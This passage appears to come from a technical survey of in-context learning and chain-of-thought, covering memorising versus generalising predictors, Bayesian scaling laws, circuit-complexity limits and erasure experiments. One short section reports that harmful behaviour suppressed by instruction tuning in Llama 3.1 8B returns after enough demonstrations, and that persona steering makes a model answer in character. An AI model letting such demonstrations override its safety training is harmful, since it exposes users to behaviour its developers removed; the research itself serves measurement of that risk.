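Their simplest training task uses urns that hold several types of ball, each urn in its own proportions. Before training, the researchers randomly create a fixed number of urns, $D$, called the task diversity. For each training sequence, they pick one of these urns and draw balls from it with replacement, and the transformer learns to predict the next ball.

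The memorising predictor treats the $D$ training urns as the only possibilities. It works out how probable each urn is, given the balls drawn so far, and averages their proportions accordingly. The generalising predictor has a much wider prior, in which every possible mixture of balls is equally likely. The calculation then reduces to counting. If $n_k$ of the $n$ balls so far are of type $k$, and there are $m$ types, the probability that the next ball is of type $k$ is

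$$\frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}$$

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent, with the rest blue. After three red balls and one blue, the first urn is 16 times as probable as the second (0.8³ × 0.2 against 0.2³ × 0.8). The memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.76, and the generalising predictor gives it (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. Memorising works better as long as the balls come from a training urn. But if 100 draws from a new urn produce 60 red balls, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.8, while the generalising predictor gives it 61/102, or about 0.6.

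Wurgaft and colleagues also used two tasks that look more like ordinary demonstrations. In linear regression, a sequence lists noisy input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule. The memorising predictor averages over the rules from training, while the generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard way to estimate a linear rule from noisy data. In classification, a sequence lists labelled items and ends with a noisy copy of one of them as the query. The memorising predictor ignores the context and relies on the labels of the training items, while the generalising predictor copies the labels of context items that resemble the query.

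The transformers soon behaved like the memorising predictor when they had few training tasks, and like the generalising one when they had many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and memorised later, so further training made them worse at new tasks. Other researchers had described both effects in 2023, but it was unclear why a network would first learn a solution that does worse on its training tasks.

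### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. They model the transformer's output $h$ as a weighted average of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$:

$$h = w\,M + (1 - w)\,G, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

The number $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of memorising. Its first part measures fit, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks and $N$ is the number of training steps. Its second part penalises complexity, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that implement each predictor. No general method can compute these lengths, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored tables with four standard programs and used the size of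 the smallest file. A memorising program has to store every urn, so $K_M$ grows with $D$.

Of the formula's three fitted parameters, $\alpha$ determines how quickly the returns from further training diminish, $\beta$ determines how heavily complexity counts, and $\gamma$ determines how heavily fit counts.

As an invented example, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 1, and let the transformer train for 10,000 steps, so that $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ is 100. The generalising program takes 10,000 bits, and the memorising program takes 80 more bits per urn. Suppose that for some sequence the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.8 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.6.

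| | 16 urns | 32 urns |
|---|---|---|
| Loss advantage of memorising ($\Delta L$) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fit term | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Length of the memorising program, bits | 11,280 | 12,560 |
| Complexity term | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Log-odds of memorising ($\eta$) | 1.7 | −3.4 |
| Weight on memorising ($w$) | 85% | 3% |
| Predicted probability of red | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Doubling the number of urns moves almost all the weight to the generalising predictor. More training would move it back, because the fit term keeps growing with $N$ while the complexity term stays the same. With these numbers, the two predictors have equal weight after about 5,100 steps for 16 urns and about 28,000 steps for 32.

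### How well the formula predicted

For each version of a task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers at 11 levels of diversity and recorded their predictions at many points during training. This gave a grid of combinations of $N$ and $D$. They fitted the three parameters on 80 per cent of the grid, held out the rest, and repeated this for 72 grids that differed in context length, the dimension of the task and the width of the feed-forward layers.

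The formula matched the transformers' next-token predictions very closely. On average, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in regression, had a rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns, and reached an agreement of 0.92 in classification. The weight $w$ also correlated at 0.98 or better with a direct measure of where the transformer's output lay between the two predictors, although this measure was not used to fit $w$. An earlier method, which estimates a separate weight for every condition, would need more than 900 numbers for many of these grids.

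Still, the held-out conditions lie among the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. The formula applies only to sequences from the training tasks, and only after an initial period of training, whose end the researchers located with a rule of thumb. In three of the classification grids, the compressed file sizes gave the wrong balance between the predictors, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalising program's code by five, which in effect added another fitted number.

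They also derived three new predictions and checked them on balls and urns. First, at a fixed diversity, the shift towards memorising should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$, and it did. Second, behaviour should change fastest near the point where the two weights are equal. It did, but the researchers calculated the rate of change from the S-shaped curves they had just fitted, so this adds little to the first check.

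The prediction about time is more informative. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which memorising takes over, which should rise more than proportionally with the number of urns, as in the example above. To test this, they trained transformers on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The switch came disproportionately later as the number of urns rose, but the last two switches they observed came later than the formula predicted. These results also required a learning rate that fell during training. At a constant rate, the move towards memorising levelled off before it was complete, which the formula doesn't account for.

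### A forecast with nothing fitted

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) objects that a formula with fitted parameters describes how the two predictors compete but doesn't explain from the data alone when each should win. It derives the answer for the urn task from statistical theory.

Their argument is based on the number of unknowns. With $D$ urns and $m$ types of ball, there are about $Dm$ proportions to learn, and a network can't specialise in the training urns until it has trained on more balls than that. For an ideal learner, the remaining excess loss is roughly the number of unknowns divided by twice the number of training balls, so ten balls per unknown would leave an excess of about 0.05 nats. The counting rule is much simpler, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of urns. So when there are many urns, a transformer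 has enough data to learn the counting rule well before it has enough to learn the urns.

Transformers with a single block followed both predicted scales. With 512 urns and 32 types of ball, for example, there are about 16,000 proportions, the same as the number of balls in 128 training sequences of 128 balls each.

On this account, the data needed for memorising grows in proportion to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that training time grows faster than that. The two results need not conflict, because Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best training settings and counted data, while the earlier experiments counted steps under a largely fixed training procedure. Cagnetta and Christensen also dislike the word "memorising", since the network stores the proportions of the urns rather than the sequences it saw, and can predict new sequences from the same urns well.

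### Four predictors for Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how transformers carry out these two calculations, using data in which order matters. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each of their chains had ten states, so a table of 100 transition probabilities describes it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains.

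A network can again memorise the chains or generalise, but now it can also base its predictions on either how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another. In the sequence A B A B A B A, a predictor using single-state counts would favour A as the next state, because A has occurred four times and B three times. A predictor using pair counts would favour B, because B has followed A every time. Combining the two choices gives four candidate predictors, and Gibson and colleagues found a different internal pattern behind each.

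| Predictor | First attention layer | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from single states | Spreads attention almost evenly over the sequence | A feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Memorising, using single states | Spreads attention almost evenly over the sequence | Feed-forward layers combine the average with the current state and retrieve a stored chain |
| Generalising from pairs | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer, an induction head, finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
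| Memorising, using pairs | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer averages over all pairs, and a feed-forward layer uses the average to retrieve a stored chain |

The researchers identified these circuits by ablating one connection at a time and measuring how much the prediction changed. When the network memorises pairs, the second attention layer computes an average that acts as a function vector. When they copied this average from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the transformer predicted the next state using the first chain's transition probabilities.

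All the transformers began by generalising from single states. With few chains, they then memorised, first using single states and gradually shifting to pairs. With more than about 94 chains, they instead switched abruptly to generalising from pairs, and many later memorised.

### What opening the network adds

A close behavioural fit can't show which mechanism produces the behaviour. Gibson and colleagues made an induction head impossible by forcing the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly. Given a wide enough residual stream, the transformer still went through the same four stages, but it used the averaged vector to generalise from pairs. Two networks could therefore match the same predictor equally well, even if ablating induction heads would make only one of them fail.

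Examining the network's circuits also helped to explain the boundary at 94 chains. According to Gibson and colleagues, whichever circuit forms first takes over the prediction and suppresses the learning of the other. They tested this by intervening on each circuit. Slowing only the growth of the induction circuit raised the boundary by a factor of about two, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain raised it by a factor of ten. A purely behavioural formula would not predict that either intervention would work.

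However, the race makes some outcomes hard to forecast. The researchers trained 64 transformers with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some soon developed an induction head, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues depends only on training time and diversity, so a single set of fitted parameters would give the same weight for all 64.

The two studies also disagree about very long training. In the behavioural formula, enough training always makes memorising dominate if it has the lower loss. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their transformer could never memorise more than about 7,000 chains, because its last feed-forward layer can't retrieve more tables than that. In a stripped-down model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the feed-forward part lowered the limit tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how training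 time grows with the number of chains, so it is less secure than the boundary at 94. But a capacity limit is plausible, and the behavioural formula's complexity penalty is a poor substitute for one, since enough training always overcomes it.

They also predicted when an induction head would form during training. They simplified the transformer until they could calculate how the head starts to grow, and concluded that for sequences of length $n$ it should appear after a number of training steps proportional to $n/\log n$. A less simplified transformer followed this rule when they trained it with a basic form of gradient descent. More sophisticated training methods introduce effects that the theory leaves out.

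### Language models have no list of urns

These forecasts depend on knowing the training tasks. Nobody has a list of them for a large language model, whose training text contains an unknown number of overlapping tasks. Without that list, one can't write down the memorising predictor or calculate its loss or its length in bits. The same problem affects a theoretical result in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), which splits a model's error into its distance from the ideal Bayesian predictor and the error that even the ideal predictor would make because the task is uncertain. Measuring the two parts separately would require knowing the ideal predictor.

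The best reply is to estimate the priors from the model's behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability of the next correct example after $n$ demonstrations. In its two-task form, it is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_1 P_1^{\,kn+1} + \rho_2 P_2^{\,kn+1}}{\rho_1 P_1^{\,kn} + \rho_2 P_2^{\,kn}}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the prior of the task being demonstrated, $\rho_2$ is the prior of the alternative, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that the two tasks give to a correct example, and $k$ is the amount of evidence in each demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of only 0.1 but gives correct examples a probability of 0.9, while the alternative has a prior of 0.9 and gives them 0.3. With $k = 1$, the formula gives 0.36 without demonstrations, 0.60 after two and 0.84 after four.

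Arora and colleagues first tried this on small transformers trained on the kind of artificial data Xie and colleagues had introduced. They fitted the formula to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was 4.9 per cent of the average value, compared with 6.2 per cent for the best of three formulas with no Bayesian basis. They also compared how well the formulas fit the curves of seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The Bayesian formula's average error was 16.3 per cent, and the other formulas' average errors ranged from 16.0 to 16.8 per cent. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference.

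The fitted priors can still be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained to follow instructions had a lower prior for harmful behaviour than the base version, but the behaviour returned after enough demonstrations of it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, obtained a closer match with the instruction-trained version of the same model. Their prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would agree with a statement, with answers that all fitted a persona such as a narcissist. They also steered the model by adding a vector for the persona to its activations. They predicted the log-odds of an answer in character as

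$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,s$$

where $N$ is now the number of demonstrations, $s$ is the strength of the steering, and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted. The constant $b$ is the prior. If $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the persona takes over after 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts this to four.

At steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues held out, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98. The predicted and observed numbers of demonstrations at which the persona takes over correlated at 0.97. The formula can therefore forecast a pretrained model's behaviour, which is useful because such takeovers can be sudden. But it covers only choices between two options, and it describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Its prior also has to come from measurements on the persona in question, so the formula can't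 predict behaviour on a task that nobody has tried.

The models in these experiments all answer without first writing out their reasoning. Chain of thought is hard to add to the Bayesian account. Demonstrations bring in outside information about the task, but an ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing new about the task from a chain it had generated from its own beliefs. Since writing a chain nevertheless often makes a model more accurate, the gain must come from something these formulas leave out. The obvious candidate is the extra computation a model does while it writes.

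## Chain of thought as extra serial computation

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. In one forward pass, each layer can use only the outputs of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A longer prompt adds positions that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't raise that limit.

Writing tokens lets a model do more serial computation than a single forward pass allows. The top layer's result becomes a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass, where every layer can use it. Attention alone can't provide this, because a head in layer 20 reads earlier positions only as they stood after layer 19. It can't use a result that first appeared in layer 60 unless the model has written that result down. A chain of 200 tokens gives the model 200 passes in a row, each of which can start from the results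 of the one before.

### Five cups in a row

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The prompt lists some moves and asks which cup ends up first.

| Move | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and third cups | E A B C D |
| Reverse the row | D C B A E |

A model using chain of thought can write out the right-hand column. Each row depends only on the previous row and the next move, so 400 moves need a longer chain but no extra layers.

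A model that answers directly has to combine all the moves in one pass. It can use fewer layers by combining the moves in pairs. The first two moves together turn A B C D E into E B A C D. The last two together rearrange any row into its fifth, fourth, second, third and first cups. Applying that rearrangement to E B A C D gives D C B A E. The model can work out both pairs at the same time and then combine the two results, so four moves take two rounds. In general, $n$ moves take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is 7 for 128 moves and 10 for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly with $n$, while the number of layers is fixed.

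Some long tasks don't need these rounds. A model can find where a dial points after many turns by adding up the turns, and an attention head can average over all of them at once. Tracking cups is harder because the order of the moves matters. Starting from A B C D E, swapping the first two cups and then moving the last one to the front gives E B A C D, but making the same moves in the opposite order gives A E B C D.

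### What chains of different lengths make possible

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) show how the length of a transformer's chain of thought affects which problems it can solve. Both papers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

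| Chain length for an input of $n$ tokens | Formal class | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | Within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Counting, sorting, multiplying and other tasks that parallel work can finish in a fixed number of rounds |
| About $\log n$ | Still within $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | Nothing more |
| About $n$ | At least all regular languages | Following any process with a fixed number of states, such as five cups |
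| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathrm{P}$ | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A chain of logarithmic length adds no computational power because there are so few possible chains. Ten tokens from a two-symbol vocabulary, for example, allow only 1,024. A fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one the model would have generated. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a looser upper bound for such chains, the class $\mathrm{L}$ of problems solvable in logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues tightened it to $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

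For long chains, Li and colleagues use one token per gate of a circuit. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the prompt or the chain, a feed-forward layer computes the gate, and the model outputs the result. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use one token per step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Li and colleagues get a slightly larger class, $\mathrm{P/poly}$, because they allow a different network for every input length.

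*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that a chain of thought, which writes one result per token, needs about as many steps as a calculation has parts. A model that feeds its internal vectors back into itself, without writing tokens, needs only as many steps as the calculation has levels. For 128 shuffles, that means 7 rounds instead of 128 written rows.

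The limits for short or missing chains hold for any weights, so training can't remove them. They assume that the number of layers stays fixed as inputs grow, and that each number inside the network has about $\log n$ bits, enough to count the positions in the prompt (17 bits for 100,000 tokens). With a constant number of bits, Li and colleagues place a single pass in a smaller class, $\mathrm{AC}^0$, whose circuits lack majority gates and can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a modified rescaling step. The claim that a single pass can't solve the cups problem depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ differs from $\mathrm{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*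 (2026) still places essentially all known results about transformers without a chain inside $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

These results apply as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer. The theory therefore predicts that a model answering directly will fail on long enough shuffles, but it doesn't predict whether failure will start at 10 moves or at 10,000.

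### Small transformers on the cup problem

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five items. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, which is chance for five possible answers. A chain also gives the model more to learn from, since it contains the intermediate results. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers trained other models to predict those results at each position, without feeding them back in as input. These models still did much worse on shuffles than the models with a chain, though they did well at adding numbers modulo 7, where order doesn't matter, on sequences of moderate length.

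He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned the theory into a numerical forecast. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Suppose an experimenter lets a model finish its chain and then replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it. The answer now comes from a fixed number of passes over the question and some filler, so

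$$\text{accuracy with the chain erased} \;\le\; \max_{C}\; \Pr\left[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is a random input, $y(x)$ is its correct answer and $C$ ranges over those circuits. It makes no difference how the model was trained.

Their main test is the word problem of the group $A_5$, which is to find the product of a list of group elements. In terms of five cups, each move is an even number of swaps, so there are 60 possible arrangements. If the conjecture holds, transformers without a chain can do no better on long inputs than guessing, which is right 1.67 per cent of the time. Transformers trained with a chain scored 100 per cent at every length up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent.

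They also trained models to answer without a chain, using the correct running product at every position as a training target. Models with two layers could track about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of moves a model could track. These numbers are measured, since the theory gives only the general pattern.

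Two other results show that a model may fail to learn a computation well within its capacity. In the first, researchers trained four-layer models to write down only every second product, or every fourth, and so on. All of these models did no better than chance, even though a network of that size can track 30 moves without any chain and so should easily combine two in one pass. In the second, transformers without a chain reached only 25 per cent on the word problem for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, another group with 60 elements, which a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

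### Longer problems than those in training

A model can have enough computing power for a long problem and still fail because it was trained only on short ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to track shuffles with a chain of thought. How well the trained model handles longer problems depends on the task. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any given position to any other, and a model trained on short problems of this kind also solves much longer ones. With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move a given cup to a given place. These alternatives draw some of the model's attention away from the right move, and the model succeeds only up to a constant multiple of the training length. The paper's experiments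 showed the same contrast.

They also proved that such a model can teach itself to solve longer problems. It writes chains of thought for problems twice as long as before, trains on those chains, and can then solve problems twice as long again.

Chains of thought that must generalise to inputs of any length are more limited. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved within an idealised model of learning that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, such chains solve only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Under these conditions, the gain in the table above disappears. A transformer that tracks five cups through any number of moves exists in theory, but training on short examples won't reliably produce it.

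Kraus and colleagues trace the difficulty to two operations that transformers don't learn to do at arbitrary lengths: copying long strings and finding the most recent mention of something. To avoid these operations, they give each memory location a unique label, a "signpost", and record each change as a pair, such as "from 3 to 5", so that the model can work out the current value by counting changes. With an unlimited supply of signposts, chains in this format can simulate any Turing machine and still generalise to longer problems. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch failed on longer problems with plain chains, and both format changes helped. Both also helped pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion weights when included in the prompt. The format of the chain can therefore affect how long a problem a model can solve, even when the prompts call for the same reasoning.

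### Erasing the chains of reasoning models

He and colleagues also tried their erasure test on four open models trained to reason at length, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They let each model finish its reasoning on competition mathematics, then deleted the reasoning or replaced it with filler, random tokens or copies of the question, and forced an immediate answer. With filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, and by 69 on the 2025 AIME. The models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the MATH-500 problems without a chain of thought.

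The researchers then kept only the first part of each chain. If accuracy rises with the amount kept, the model may be finishing the reasoning internally, or it may be copying an answer that the kept part already contains. To tell these apart, they searched the kept text for the correct answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers, per cent | Correct answer already in the kept text, per cent |
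|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| Half | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| Three quarters | 60.0 | 68.3 |

Accuracy stays slightly below the share of problems whose answer already appears in the partial solution, so there is little sign that the model can finish a solution without writing out the remaining steps. This check is rough, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000 and one can appear in a calculation by accident. The comparison also uses averages, so the problems the model gets right may not be the ones whose answer already appears.

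Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling its individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain, even though the answer remained intact in 33 to 45 per cent of the shuffled chains. He et al. prove that two models with identical chains can react to shuffling in opposite ways, so this drop reflects how a model reads scrambled text more than it reflects the original reasoning.

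A control experiment counts against concluding from the large losses that the problems can't be solved without a chain. He and colleagues put the $A_5$ problem into words for Qwen3 models, describing an object turned between 60 named orientations. With four turns, Qwen3-32B scored 62 per cent with its chain and 1 per cent with filler. They then changed the rules so that the turns added up, as on a dial, which a single pass can in principle handle. The scores were almost the same, 60 and 1 per cent. They had expected hardly any loss here, and they report that this prediction failed. Erasing the chain also reduced their small transformers' accuracy on the dial problem to chance, although models trained without a chain could solve it.

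Erasure shows that a model relied on its chain of thought, but not that the task required one. The ceilings of AIME and MATH-500 are unknown, so the losses from erasure on these benchmarks can't show how much of the work had to be serial.

### Which ordinary tasks benefit

If chain of thought helps by adding serial steps, it should help most on tasks with many steps that depend on each other. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answering from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, accuracy rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent.

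Sprague and colleagues' own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95 per cent of the total gain from chain of thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution, for instance by setting up equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and giving the plan to an external solver worked better still.

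The serial account roughly predicts this pattern, but the fit is loose. The question about Ana's pens takes one multiplication and one subtraction, and a model with dozens of layers should have room for both in a single pass. Yet chains produced some of their largest gains, up to 66.9 points, on GSM8K, whose problems are of this type. The limit there is probably what models have learned to do in one pass rather than how many layers they have. Chains also produced no overall gain on MuSiQue, even though its questions require linking several facts, so the number of steps in a problem isn't enough to predict how much a chain will help.

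Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the other factors in a single task. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one $k$ places further on in the alphabet. GPT-4 almost never decoded seven-letter words directly, but averaged 32 per cent when it wrote out one letter at a time. The researchers modelled its success with a logistic regression:

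$$\text{log-odds of success} = b_0 + b_1 \log p_{\text{out}} + b_2 \log p_{\text{in}} + b_3 f_k + b_4 k + b_5 \min(k,\, 26-k)$$

Here $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the probabilities of the decoded and the coded word according to a smaller language model, and $f_k$ is how often a shift of $k$ appears in web text. The last term counts the steps through the alphabet by the shorter route. Everything except $p_{\text{in}}$ had a significant effect. Accuracy rose from 26 per cent on improbable words to 70 per cent on common ones. It peaked at a shift of 13, even though that shift needs the most steps, because internet forums use that cipher to hide spoilers. The researchers fitted the formula on 100 words in each of five probability groups and checked it on 50 others, where it reproduced the main trends. The 25 shifts and the kind of prompt stayed the same, so this tested the formula's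 predictions only for new words.

Every chain in this study had one line per letter, so a larger shift added no written steps. A shift of 12 was harder to decode than a shift of 1 because the model had to count further within a line. An extra forward pass gives a model room for another step but doesn't guarantee that it gets the step right.

When GPT-4 had to write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, it did about as badly as without a chain, so it needed the letters and not just the extra passes. But the final answer didn't always follow from the letters. With a shift of 4, GPT-4 wrote a wrong letter and still gave the right word in 34 of 100 cases when the word was common, and in 1 of 100 when it was a nonsense string. With a shift of 13, the figures were 55 and 19. The last pass evidently combines the chain with what the model has memorised or assigns high probability to.

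### Newer models and hidden reasoning

The broad pattern still holds for some recent benchmarks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports that on OptimalThinkingBench (2025), extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but has little or no benefit in 72 other domains. Models can also now do more in a single pass. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters of a string, Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on four tasks that it had nearly mastered.

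Factual questions fit the pattern less well. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with reasoning on and off (or at its minimal setting) on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1 to 41.4 per cent on SimpleQA and from 14.6 to 64.9 per cent on FRAMES. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 3 points on either. Recalling one fact shouldn't take many serial steps, so the serial-computation account doesn't explain GPT-5's gain on SimpleQA. Part of its gain on FRAMES comes from answering more often. About 75 per cent of its responses were neither correct nor hallucinated without reasoning, compared with about 20 per cent with reasoning.

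All these gains depend on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. Many models do reason in such answers. When the researchers told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. Sprague and colleagues checked in their own experiments that direct answers came early in the output, but the results in their literature survey depend on how the original papers obtained direct answers.

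Forcing a model to answer directly, instead of asking it to, can considerably change the measured gain from chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models, and the most accurate one gained 2.7 points when the comparison was a requested direct answer and 16.0 points when it was a forced one. For about one pair of models in five, switching from asking to forcing reversed which model gained more.

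It also reversed the measured effect of adding five demonstrations in arithmetic. Estimates of the interaction between demonstrations and reasoning could therefore have the wrong sign if the model is only asked to answer directly, because the direct-answering scores may already include some of the benefit of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the model's answer with "The answer is". The problem is harder to avoid with flagship models, because users can no longer switch reasoning off.

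## What happens inside a model while it writes a chain of thought

A longer chain gives a model more forward passes, so researchers who want to know what happens inside the model may have hundreds to examine. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) made the problem manageable by studying only ten predictions in a chain with a fixed format.

### Ten predictions in a short chain

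One study gave Llama-2 7B problems about invented creatures. In one, the model has to decide whether Max is bright, given that Max is a lempus, all lempuses are tumpuses and tumpuses are bright. The model can't have learned anything about lempuses in training, so it has to rely on the prompt. Six demonstrations showed it how to reply in five short sentences, which for this problem would be "Max is lempus", "Lempus is tumpus", "Max is tumpus", "Tumpus is bright" and "Max is bright".

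In each sentence, the model must predict the subject and the word after "is". Choosing the subject, such as "Max", counts as a decision. The model must copy the word after "is" when the question already states the fact, as with "Max is lempus", and infer it from earlier statements in the third and fifth sentences.

The researchers turned every prediction into a separate prompt so that they could patch a text that keeps growing. For "Max is tumpus", the prompt consisted of the question and the chain up to "Max is", and they evaluated only the next word. They replaced the outputs of all attention heads at a chosen position with average values, restored one head at a time, and measured how much the prediction recovered. For copying, they used a simpler measure, which was how strongly each head attended to the word to be copied.

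The heads that Dutta and colleagues selected for decisions, copying and inference overlapped heavily, though they had expected three separate groups. The heads selected for inference could handle all ten predictions. With 361 to 549 of its 1,024 heads left, the model still made 88 to 100 per cent of the predictions it got right when intact.

That result is weaker than it sounds because each prediction started from a correct chain and had its own selection of heads. If errors were independent, the ten success rates together would imply a completely correct chain only about 59 per cent of the time. The researchers kept heads with unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, so the score doesn't simply rank heads by importance. The intact model wrote the whole chain correctly for only 35.9 per cent of the problems, and the circuit, which describes the predictions that succeed, can't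 forecast which chains will fail.

### A change around the middle layers

The same study found that heads mostly promoted words that the model associates with the current word from training until around layer 16 of 32, after which they increasingly promoted words that had followed the current word in the prompt. All the heads that wrote a step's answer into the last position were in layer 16 or later. A probe that judged whether two creatures were related did best on activations from layers 10 to 15, and adding demonstrations hardly changed its best accuracy.

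These observations are consistent with each other, but they are correlational because the researchers did not intervene on the change. They also read each head's output as if it were the model's final output, which ignores what later layers do with it.

They also traced where the answer-writing heads got their information by following each head's strongest attention backwards through the layers. The same word could come from the question, from the chain so far, or from a demonstration that happened to use the same invented name. The information came more from the chain when the model was making an inference, and from the question when it was copying. The model therefore seems to use its chain without depending on it entirely, so if someone changed one word of the chain, the original word might still reach the answer from the question.

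### A loop built from two attention heads

Researchers can follow every step in a much smaller model. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on tasks that update a running result. One such task, parity, is to determine whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The model reads the whole list and an end-of-input marker, then writes what the running result was after each item.

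Take the list 1, 0, 1, 1, with the end marker in position 5. To write each new result, the model goes through these steps:

1. The head in the first layer attends to the end marker and retrieves its position.
2. The first feed-forward layer subtracts that position from the current one and adds 1, which gives the number of the next item to read.
3. The head in the second layer attends to that item and copies it.
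4. The second feed-forward layer combines the item with the last result, which is already in the residual stream because it is the current token.

| Current token | Its position | Next item to read | Value of that item | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
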